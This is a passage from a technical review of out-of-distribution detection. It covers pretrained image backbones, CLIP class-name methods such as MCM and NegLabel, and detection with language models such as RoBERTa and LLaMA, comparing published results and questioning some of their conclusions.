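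Updating the backbone's weights almost removed the problem. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on ImageNet-30 rose from 80.0% to 99.1% for DINO and from 69.4% to 93.0% for MoCo v2. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the backbone forgetting what it had learned about the ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning could also have helped by drawing the CIFAR-10 classes closer together.

### Nearest neighbours and image resolution

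Miyai and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no fine-tuning. It uses the frozen features, without the classification head, to measure the distance from the test image to its nearest neighbour among the task's training images. On CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30, this score had an AUROC between 99.95% and 100% for all seven backbones, including the one for which softmax confidence was no better than guessing. CLIP's AUROC rose from 68.0% with softmax confidence to 99.97%.

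A near-perfect score on photographs of everyday objects suggests that the detector may have had an easier cue than content. The CIFAR images were blurry because the researchers enlarged them from 32 to 224 pixels wide to suit the backbones, whereas the ImageNet photographs were sharp. If the features encode sharpness, a distance score can separate the two sets regardless of what the pictures show. This explanation is an inference from how Miyai and colleagues prepared the images. They did not test it, but several of their other results are relevant to it.

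In one of these results, CIFAR-10 is the task and CIFAR-100 is OOD. Both sets contain enlarged images, so resolution does not distinguish them, and the nearest-neighbour score fell to between 77% and 84% for the four ResNet-50 backbones. The softmax did better, with 85% to 88%. The two sets also have similar content, so the loss of the resolution cue cannot explain the whole drop.

The other two tasks consist of ordinary photographs, for which blur from enlarging 32-pixel images cannot be the cue:

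| Backbone | Food-101 against ImageNet-30, softmax | Food-101 against ImageNet-30, neighbours | Caltech-101 against 20 ImageNet classes, softmax | Caltech-101 against 20 ImageNet classes, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 93.6% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 68.7% | 99.8% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| ViT-S, labels | 88.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 84.0% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 97.9% |

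The method was almost perfect on Food-101 without that cue. But Food-101 contains only dishes, so a detector can tell most other photographs from food by their general subject. Caltech-101 is closer to the hard case because it has 101 kinds of object. On it, the nearest-neighbour distance still helped the self-supervised backbones considerably but made almost no difference to the label-pretrained ones. Its scores were 96% to 99% instead of 100%. The remedy therefore seems to work, but the perfect scores on CIFAR probably overstate how well.

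An engineer rarely knows which kind of OOD input will arrive. Miyai and colleagues compared twelve scores with CIFAR-10 as the task and both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 as OOD inputs. Averaged over the four ResNet-50 backbones, ViM came first with 95.1%, compared with 90.3% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 84.6% for the softmax. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the directions typical of the task. It matched the distance scores on the ImageNet photographs and kept most of the logits' advantage on the CIFAR images.

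*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of methods, lists PT-OOD detection as a separate task, but direct tests on newer backbones are scarce. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), which used frozen DINOv3 features, found that a different way of training the head improved softmax-based detection without reducing accuracy. Its OOD images were CIFAR images and house numbers, so it doesn't show whether a DINOv3 probe would be as overconfident on sharp web photographs as the older DINO was.

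### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

The failure of softmax confidence on familiar photographs fits a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025). The paper argues that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, which the common scores don't measure. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Either quantity can be low for an OOD input and high for an ID one.

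In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs, the OOD class, almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%. As with the toy network that had learned only wheels, a score computed from the features cannot recover a distinction that they lack.

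To estimate how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images, although no real detector has such OOD examples. They treat whatever the oracle gets wrong as irreducible error. They then split the remaining error of the Mahalanobis distance by keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD set, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. But these directions did not transfer to other OOD sets. The best 32 directions for one set made a Vision Transformer worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals.

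Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle is only a linear classifier. If ID features lie at −1 and 1 on a line and OOD features lie at 0, a linear classifier has an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest ID point separates the two groups perfectly. Such arrangements may be uncommon in feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but the oracle's error is still an estimate rather than a strict limit.

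Logit-based scores struggle with familiar images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes, and the classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other categories of ImageNet-21k, the AUROC was around 60%.

They also report the opposite error, with classifiers as confident about a class of striped textures as about ID images. Some of that confidence was justified, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that photographs in this class often show a zebra's stripes, and zebras are an ImageNet class.

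### Common remedies and the limits of density

Li and colleagues also examine several proposed fixes. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of OOD examples. In their test, it improved detection on most sets but reduced accuracy on known classes in new conditions by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only when the examples in that class resembled the OOD inputs. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice.

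Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty in a classifier's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of in-distribution data grows, and in a test with three classes, detection got worse as the data grew. More data about the task should not make a detector worse, which suggests that these methods measure the wrong kind of uncertainty.

Modelling the ID data directly does not fully escape the objection either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD rises with the ratio

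p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a density model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the ID data scores an input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that simply treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar gets 92.1%, the best possible result. The density model loses because it flags numbers such as −2, which are rare among ID inputs but even rarer among OOD ones.

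Building the second detector requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie. If half of them came from a Gaussian around −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 50%, and distance from 0 would become the best possible score, with an AUROC still at 85.5%. So the example proves that no detector built from ID data alone can be the best one for every kind of OOD input. This is weaker than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the whole approach is misspecified.

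### Scale, exposure and frozen features

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps but doubt that scale will remove the problem. They compared twelve models of different sizes, up to the giant version of DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error exceeded 5% even with this model, and the best of six ordinary scores always did worse than the oracle. The maximum logit wrongly accepted 80% of OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and still accepted 45% with the giant DINOv2.

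In a separate comparison of 54 models, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had a much higher AUROC with the softmax score than other strong models of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21k images, so these networks had learned from the OOD classes. This exposure appears to have helped detection, whereas it hurt the self-supervised backbones in Miyai and colleagues' experiments. The two results are consistent if the effect of exposure depends on whether pretraining taught the network to separate those classes, as ImageNet-21k pretraining would because it uses labels.

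Other evidence gives less support to the idea that exposure helps detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-21k pretraining especially improved detection of the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21k covers, and found no substantial difference from the other classes. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that pretraining on larger datasets did not harm detection of easier OOD classes but worsened detection of the hardest ones, and cites exposure to those classes as the reason a decline was expected. These studies used different networks, scores and test images, so the evidence does not support a general rule that exposure helps or harms detection.

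Frozen features provide the best reply to the objection. Li and colleagues' argument is most convincing for task-specific networks. Broad pretraining rewards features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if the engineer later uses the backbone for aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Frozen DINOv2 features did well in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four OOD sets. Barkley and colleagues' results with frozen DINOv3 features and no labels would also be hard to explain if ID data could not support a useful detector.

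Using frozen features resolves only half of the objection. The relevant distinction is more likely to be present in them, but the detector still has to weigh hundreds of directions without information about which ones matter. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a similar gap in fine-tuned networks. Balachandran switched off random sets of attention heads and recorded how each network's features changed. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs using these changes, with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, while detectors fitted only to ID data did worse. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the AUROC was 88% with OOD labels and 51% to 60% without them. The study has a single author and tests an unusual set of features, but its result agrees with the oracle experiments.

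### Three aims of detection

Part of the dispute arises because "unfamiliar" can refer to three different things. An input can be novel to the task, novel to the backbone, or likely to be misclassified. For a CIFAR-100 classifier on a backbone pretrained on web photographs, these come apart as follows:

| Input | Novel to the task? | Novel to the backbone? | Likely to be misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
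| Sharp photograph of an automobile | Yes | No | Certain, as no label is right |
| Pickup truck that looks like a bus | No | No | Yes |
| Turtle seen by a thermal camera | No | Probably | Possibly |

Most benchmarks test whether a detector can identify inputs that are new to the task. A suitable score for this is the input's distance from the task's data in frozen features, preferably combined with the logits, as in ViM. The detector should accept the ambiguous truck, so a score that reacts to label uncertainty will produce false alarms.

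An engineer may care whether an input is new to the backbone because the features for such an input can be unreliable, and so can every score computed from them. The most direct check would compare the input with the pretraining data, but these are often private or too large to search. The length of the feature vector is a possible substitute. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter vectors for new CIFAR-10 images than for their training images, and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images. The same held when the two datasets swapped roles. Some other backbones show the opposite pattern, so the engineer would have to check the chosen one first. Even if this score works well, it should not flag the automobile.

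Label uncertainty is the right thing to measure for likely errors. Krumpl and colleagues' results show how the first and third aims conflict. The softmax score tends to confuse OOD inputs with misclassified ID images, which makes it a worse novelty detector but helps someone who wants to catch mistakes of either kind. GRAM does not have this tendency, so it is the better novelty detector in this respect, but it gives little warning of ordinary mistakes. Softmax confidence alone is still not enough for the third aim, because a self-supervised backbone with a linear head can be confidently wrong about the automobile.

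A system can run several detectors to give more than one kind of warning. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a two-stage design in which a filter on frozen DINOv2 features first rejects images from outside the task's general domain, and a second detector then checks the remaining images using features from a network trained for the task. Each stage adds false alarms. If both accept 95% of ID images, the system may accept as few as 90%, so the engineer has to set the two thresholds together.

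## What do class names and text add to detection?

Most detectors learn what belongs to a task from example images. With CLIP, an engineer can instead list the names of the task's classes, and can also name things outside the task. How well this works depends on how closely CLIP's features reflect the meanings of those names.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both together on batches of N images and their N captions. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, meaning the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The loss for image i is

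L_i = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ))]

A second loss compares each caption with all N images in the same way. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity of matching pairs and reducing that of mismatched pairs. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07 and ending near 0.01.

This loss favours features that help CLIP pick the right caption. Suppose a batch contains a photo of a red pickup truck on a beach and a photo of a turtle on a beach, with captions that mention all of this. The truck and the turtle help to tell these captions apart, but the beach doesn't. The colour becomes useful if the batch also contains a blue truck. Detecting a dent in the bumper that no caption mentions wouldn't lower the loss, so CLIP may learn no feature for it.

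### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned CLIP into a detector that needs only the names of the ID classes. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), takes three steps:

1. Put each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a turtle" and compute its text features.
2. Compute the cosine similarity s_c between the test image and each class c.
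3. Apply a softmax with temperature τ and keep the largest result.

MCM = the largest exp(s_c/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)) over all classes c

A high score means a familiar image. The temperature can reverse the ranking of two images, as in this invented example with three class names:

| Photograph | "Pickup truck" | "Bus" | "Turtle" | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup truck (ID) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.353 | 0.88 |
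| Dog (OOD) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.342 | 0.96 |

At τ = 0.01, CLIP's own setting, the score depends almost entirely on the lead of the best name over the second best. The truck loses because it also looks a bit like a bus. At τ = 1 the exponentials are nearly linear, and the score is approximately

MCM ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (s_max − s_mean)/τ)

The score now depends on the gap between the best name and the average name, which is 0.06 for the truck and 0.027 for the dog. Raising τ further brings the scores closer together but hardly changes their order. Accordingly, Ming and colleagues found similar results at τ = 1 and τ = 10.

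The largest cosine alone would also have ranked these two photographs correctly. But if all three of the dog's cosines were 0.08 higher, its largest would be 0.29, above the truck's. MCM would not change, because adding the same amount to every cosine does not affect the softmax. In CLIP, the overall level of the cosines seems to be mostly unhelpful for detection, at least when there are many classes. With ImageNet-1K as the task, the average FPR95 was 69.1% for the largest cosine and 42.7% for MCM. With breeds of cats and dogs as the task, the largest cosine did slightly better, at 0.1% against 1.7%.

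Ming and colleagues also prove that a softmax with a high enough temperature τ does at least as well as the largest cosine, provided that an OOD image is about equally similar to every class name except the best match. For a task with 100 ImageNet classes, they estimate that τ must exceed 0.65, and they use 1. The estimate relies on a detection threshold of 0.011 that they read off a plot. A threshold of 0.0105 would raise the required temperature to about 1.25, which is above the value they use, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

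### Results on ImageNet

In 2022 it was notable that a detector could do well on ImageNet-1K without any training images. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with detectors that had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, using plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and textures as OOD data:

| Detector | Labelled images? | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP model, MCM | No | 91.5% | 38.2% |
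| Large CLIP model, linear probe, maximum softmax probability | Yes | 85.7% | 53.7% |
| Large CLIP model, linear probe, energy | Yes | 93.5% | 29.4% |
| Large Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | Yes | 89.0% | 43.7% |

Detection using class names beat two of the three trained detectors, but not the linear probe with the energy score. The base-sized CLIP model reached 90.8% with MCM. Averaging the text features of five phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of a turtle", lowered the large model's FPR95 further, to 35.2%.

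Ming and colleagues also computed the Mahalanobis distance on the base-sized model's image features, which gave an AUROC of only 73.1%. They take this as a sign that text adds information, but part of the difference probably comes from the choice of score, since the plain Mahalanobis distance is poorly suited to CLIP's features.

### Naming what lies outside the task

MCM has trouble with near-OOD images. An automobile image might have cosines of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.12 with the three names above, which gives a score of 0.351 at τ = 1, almost the same as the truck image's. One remedy is to add "automobile" to the list and measure how much of the softmax probability goes to the ID names. If the new name has a cosine of 0.30 with the automobile image and 0.25 with the truck image, the ID names receive 2% of the probability for the automobile and 96% for the truck at τ = 0.01.

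In 2021, Fort and colleagues tested a base-sized CLIP model with and without the names of the outlier classes. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, adding the ten CIFAR-10 names to the CIFAR-100 names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% (their introduction gives 94.8%). When the outliers were images of house numbers, adding just the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

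The names have to describe the outliers, since CLIP did not benefit from phrases that only meant "something else". When Fort and colleagues added phrases such as "the opposite of turtle" for every CIFAR-100 class, the AUROC was 61.4%, lower than with no extra names.

It is a strong assumption that the outliers' names are known in advance. It may hold for a factory camera that records the same few foreign objects every week, but the operator of a public web service cannot list what users will upload. ZOC, a 2022 method by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, avoids the assumption by training a text generator that suggests names for each test image. The method worked poorly with 1,000 classes, reaching an AUROC of 81.8%, about 9 points below MCM's.

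### Large lists of negative labels

Another way to avoid guessing the outliers is to add thousands of words and hope that some fit. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, took nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database. Their method, NegLabel, keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar to the ID names and computes

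NegLabel = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the ID names, B is the same sum over the negative labels, and τ = 0.01. To limit the damage from a chance match, the method splits the words into 100 groups and averages the score over the groups.

Adding negative labels can make ID and OOD images easier to tell apart, even when each label is only a weak clue. Suppose an ID image matches each negative label with a probability of 1%, and an OOD image with a probability of 1.2%. With 1,000 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 10 and 12, a difference of only 0.6 standard deviations. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 120, a difference of 2 standard deviations. This assumes that matches are independent, which is no longer true once the list contains many words with similar meanings.

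On ImageNet-1K with a base-sized CLIP model, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 90.8% and 43.9% for MCM. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of words and tried choosing them at random:

| Number of words | AUROC, least similar words | AUROC, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

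The 100 most remote words are almost useless, because they resemble neither ID nor OOD images. With 10,000 random words, the FPR95 was 34.7%, so careful selection accounts for only about half of the improvement over MCM. The default list length also performed best on the same four test sets, so the main figures are slightly optimistic.

The selection rule has two weaknesses. It favors words far from the ID names, but detecting a near-OOD image such as the automobile requires a word close to them. It also leaves out the 5% of ID names most similar to a word when scoring that word, so that a few unusual classes do not distort the list. With 1,000 classes, a synonym of one class can therefore stay on the list, where it will count against correct images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes heuristic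 selection for missing relationships in meaning and handling false negatives badly, and proposes a statistical correction.

A language model can also generate the negative labels. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar objects within an image, prompts a language model with the ID names to get candidate labels. It then scores each candidate by its similarity to the ID name it least resembles, and keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. As described, this rule could keep "automobile" because it is far from the ID name "turtle", even though it is close to another ID name, "pickup truck". That might help with near-OOD images, but the rule could equally keep a synonym of "pickup truck".

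These methods differ in what they assume about the outliers:

| Method | Source of the outside names | Assumption about OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | No ID name stands out for them |
| Outlier names, as used by Fort and colleagues | The true OOD classes | The engineer knows their classes |
| ZOC | A text generator applied to the test image | The generator can name them |
| NegLabel | A lexical database | They match its remote words more often than ID images do |
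| *NegAS* | A language model | The language model's suggestions cover them |

### Tuning the prompt

Engineers can adapt CLIP with a few labelled images per class, without changing either encoder. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors trained to make the class names match the training images better. CoOp, a common version, learns one set of vectors, and CoCoOp also adjusts them to each input image. Tip-Adapter keeps the prompt fixed and stores the features of the training images, so a test image can match either a class's name or its examples.

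Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested these methods with 16 images per class. With Caltech-101 as the task, the average FPR95 over the same four kinds of OOD data was:

| Method | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 6.4% |
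| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 5.0% |

All three methods helped, and Tip-Adapter achieved most of the gain without any training. A few example images evidently add information that the class names lack. Prompt tuning shifted the features by only a few degrees, moving ID images closer to their nearest class and OOD images farther from theirs.

The temperature still matters after tuning. With CoOp on a slightly smaller CLIP model, FPR95 was 26.4% at CLIP's default temperature and 6.2% at the temperature MCM uses.

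The benefit is less certain on ImageNet-1K. Ming and Li report an FPR95 of 37.7% for CoOp with MCM, about 5 points better than the same CLIP model without tuning. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) trained CoOp themselves and measured an average of 44.2%, slightly worse than the 42.6% they measured for CLIP's original similarities. CoOp's FPR95 on plants and animals had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

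LoCoOp, a 2023 variant of CoOp, also trains the prompt on background regions of the ID images, as stand-ins for OOD content. In the same comparison, it lowered average FPR95 from CoOp's 44.2% to 38.9%. On three near-OOD sets, it lowered FPR95 from 62.0% to 57.2%, but AUROC stayed at 82%. Backgrounds are probably better stand-ins for scenes than for objects that resemble the task's classes.

### What names leave out

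A class name is more useful the more closely CLIP's associations with it match its meaning in the task. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. A factory's part numbers would give CLIP almost no useful information. Names also carry little information about appearance, so disease names do not help detect a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

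Textures pose a related problem. MCM's FPR95 on them was 58% with the base-sized CLIP model and 60% with the large one, although the large model did better on the other three test sets. With 10,000 negative labels, FPR95 was still 44% on textures, compared with 2% on plants and animals, for which WordNet has many specific names.

Methods that use class names are weakest at near-OOD detection. On NINCO, Tamang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.0% for frozen CLIP with class names and 75.4% for LoCoOp. The best fine-tuned Vision Transformers in Müller and Hein's 2024 study scored about 20 points higher without using text. They had also trained on far more labelled images, so the use of text is not the only difference. Still, class names are unlikely to replace labelled images for an engineer who has plenty of them.

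### The gap between image and text features

An image and its caption are not close together in CLIP's feature space. Jiang and colleagues give typical cosine similarities of about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones, or angles of about 73 and 84 degrees. The gap can persist because the training loss depends only on how much closer the right caption is than the others.

The angles that distinguish a match from a mismatch therefore span about 11 degrees. An image's distance to a class name is also not comparable with its distance to another image, so methods that use both, such as Tip-Adapter, have to weight them. The gap between image and text embeddings helps explain why MCM, which compares an image's similarities to the different class names, usually works better than a fixed threshold on the cosine similarity.

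### Similarity under shift

CLIP classifies shifted images comparatively well, but the similarities can still become unreliable as a measure of familiarity. Jiang and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with shifted versions of ImageNet and kept the OOD images the same. The detector should still accept the shifted images:

| ID images | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 90.8% | 94.2% |
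| ImageNetV2 | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 72.2% | 87.9% |

MCM gives an image a high score only when one class name matches it much better than the others, so it may reject a sketch of a husky that resembles "husky" and "malamute" equally. NegLabel adds up the evidence for all the ID names, so confusion between two of them has little effect on its score. Its advantage here is much larger than on standard ImageNet, which suggests that summing the evidence helps, as well as adding the extra words.

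### Fusing pretrained and adapted similarities

Adapting CLIP to a task can make it overconfident about OOD images that share some superficial trait with the training data. Tamang and colleagues therefore keep the original model as a check on the adapted one. For every image they compute a frozen feature vector z₀ and an adapted one z_a, and for every class name a frozen vector t₀ and a tuned one t_a, all of length 1. The class's score is the sum of the four cosines between them:

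S = z₀·t₀ + z₀·t_a + z_a·t₀ + z_a·t_a

The method trains the adapted parts on a few images per class, using the fused scores as logits, and detects OOD images with the energy score. An image that fools only the adapted model gets a high value for the last term, but not necessarily for the others.

The results with ImageNet-1K as the task depend on which terms the score includes:

| Terms in the score | Average AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, NINCO |
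|---|---|---|
| Frozen only (z₀·t₀) | 90.7% | 74.0% |
| Adapted only (z_a·t_a) | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Both of these | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Adapted, plus frozen image with tuned name | 94.6% | 81.5% |
| All four | 95.7% | 83.4% |

Simply adding the two models' own similarities did not help. Most of the gain came from the term that compares the frozen image features with the tuned names, so preserving the image features seems to matter more than the original wording. The full method's far-OOD result is 1.5 points above NegLabel's published figure. The method needs no negative labels, but it needs labelled images. The evidence comes from the method's own developers.

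Tamang and colleagues also give a proof, but it explains little of this improvement. It shows that S is at most 4 cos(δ/2) if adaptation has rotated the image or text features by an angle δ. This bound guarantees that a threshold separates ID from OOD images only if δ for the OOD images is more than twice the largest angle between any image vector and any text vector for ID images. Frozen CLIP features of a matching image-text pair are already about 73 degrees apart, so adaptation would have to rotate the features of OOD images by more than 145 degrees, nearly reversing them.

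### Chat models that accept images

A chat model that accepts images could do the whole task. The user would list the class names and ask whether the picture shows any of them. The model could recognise an automobile as something other than a pickup truck without anyone adding "automobile" to the list. The survey by Miyai and colleagues also covers OOD detection with these larger vision-language models.

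Models that answer in text are difficult to compare directly with CLIP-based detectors, because a plain answer of "none of these" gives only one rate of missed outliers and one rate of false alarms, while AUROC and FPR95 need a graded score. An engineer could use the probability that the model assigns to that answer, if the provider reveals it, or ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives that answer. The wording of the question would affect the result, as the wording of the prompt already does in CLIP.

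## How do language models register unfamiliar inputs?

A chat model accepts any text, and its pretraining data includes so much public text that few prompts are unlike all of it. The model also has no fixed list of classes. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, notes that tasks for such models lack clear boundaries, which makes the usual idea of distribution shift harder to apply. Someone therefore has to choose a boundary before a detector can flag inputs outside it.

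### Three possible boundaries

Suppose a bank adapts a language model to answer its customers' questions. The bank could count a prompt as OOD for any of three reasons:

- The prompt is outside the task. "Who wrote Hamlet?" has nothing to do with banking, although the model knows the answer.
- The prompt is unlike the ones customers usually send. A question about a loan might qualify if it is in Welsh and comes with a long email thread.
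- The answer is beyond the model's knowledge. A customer might ask, in ordinary words, about the fee for an account that the bank launched last week.

Most experiments use the task to define which inputs are in-distribution. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state that their in-distribution data are the task's data, not the pretraining data. Researchers can then take out-of-distribution inputs from a second corpus (collection of texts), or hold out some of the classes in a single corpus.

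Text studies don't always follow the convention that a detector should accept known classes in a new style. Uppaal and colleagues treat SST-2, a corpus of short film reviews, as OOD for IMDB, a corpus of longer ones, although both use the labels positive and negative. A detector that scores high on this pair is sensitive to style, which some users would regard as a fault.

### Earlier networks and pretrained transformers

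*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa with earlier language models, including bag-of-words models, which ignore word order, and LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time. The researchers trained each model to classify SST-2 reviews, then used its maximum softmax probability to detect texts from five other corpora.

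The experiment set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD texts and measured how many film reviews the detector wrongly flagged. A random score would flag 95% of them. Many of the earlier models did about that badly or worse, and they flagged almost every review when the OOD texts were newsgroup posts. The pretrained transformers always did better than chance, but RoBERTa's confidence on OOD sentences still overlapped with its confidence on reviews.

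The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain the difference. Some of the earlier models used GloVe, word vectors learned from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT learned from only about 3 billion. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so a model built on it has to learn how words combine from the task's labels, whereas BERT learns this during pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that varied data and self-supervised training may have helped.

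Pretrained transformers also usually kept their accuracy better under distribution shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) report an exception in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. In their comparison of ten models, the transformers' representations were less robust than those of older models after exposure to noisy data. This result concerns robustness, not detection.

### Other corpora and new classes

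Detection improves greatly when it uses distances between features instead of softmax confidence. Uppaal and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance on features from a frozen RoBERTa model, with 20 Newsgroups, a corpus of online posts on 20 topics, as the in-distribution data. The AUROC for detecting text from other corpora was 100% for six corpora and 99% for a seventh. Fine-tuning the model on the newsgroup topics lowered the AUROC to between 92% and 98%, depending on the corpus and the training loss.

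The frozen model did much worse when the OOD texts were from the same corpus. Uppaal and colleagues divided the classes of a news corpus into an ID group and an OOD group:

| RoBERTa model | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 55.0% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the ID classes | 87.7% | 92.5% |

The angles between feature vectors help explain the contrast. In the frozen model, the centres of two news classes were on average only 3 degrees apart, while the average article was 9 degrees from the centre of its own class. The classes therefore overlapped, and the whole corpus formed one cluster. Texts from another corpus formed a separate cluster because they differed in subject, length and style. New classes of news article shared most of these traits with the known classes, so they fell into the same cluster.

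Fine-tuning for one pass through the data increased the angle between class centres to 89 degrees, and the average article was then 34 degrees from its own class centre. This created gaps between the known classes where unfamiliar articles could stand out. But splitting the cluster can also make texts from other corpora harder to detect, because they may then fall between the new clusters. Detection of these texts got worse as fine-tuning continued, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early.

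### Larger language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated both kinds of test with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their near-OOD data came from CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, each labelled with what the user wants (the intent). They used half of the banking intents as ID and the other half as OOD, and did the same for travel. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was:

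| Model | Film reviews against other corpora | New banking intents | New travel intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, frozen | 99.1% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| 13 billion, frozen | 99.2% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 30 billion, frozen | 99.4% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| 65 billion, frozen | 99.1% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

Every model easily detected inputs from other corpora. Detection of new intents improved mostly with the largest model, but fine-tuning the smallest one helped even more. For fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to train the model to write the name of the intent. When they instead replaced the model's output layer with an ordinary classification head, detection was worse and deteriorated more as training continued.

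The errors involve fine distinctions between intents. When "what's my account balance" was an example of a known intent, a fine-tuned RoBERTa also accepted most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these but accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which shares the word "balance" with the known intent.

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to how widely its features spread out. RoBERTa's feature vectors all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between sentences, compared with 0.47 for LLaMA. This makes cosine similarity less useful for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa was still 14 points behind on new banking intents when scored with the Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the mean and so removes a direction shared by all the vectors. The shared direction therefore accounts for at most part of LLaMA's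 advantage.

Logit-based scores were unreliable on the frozen models because a model that has not learned the task often fails to produce the class names. The smallest LLaMA model's energy score had an AUROC of 37% for distinguishing film reviews from other corpora, and fine-tuning raised it to 96%.

### Frozen features without labels

Barkley and colleagues tested newer language models with the same two label-free detectors they used on images. They averaged the features of all the tokens in each text and fitted each detector to the ID texts. In the CLINC150 test, all 150 intents were ID, and the OOD texts were requests that fit none of them. In the other test, SST film reviews were ID and texts from other corpora were OOD.

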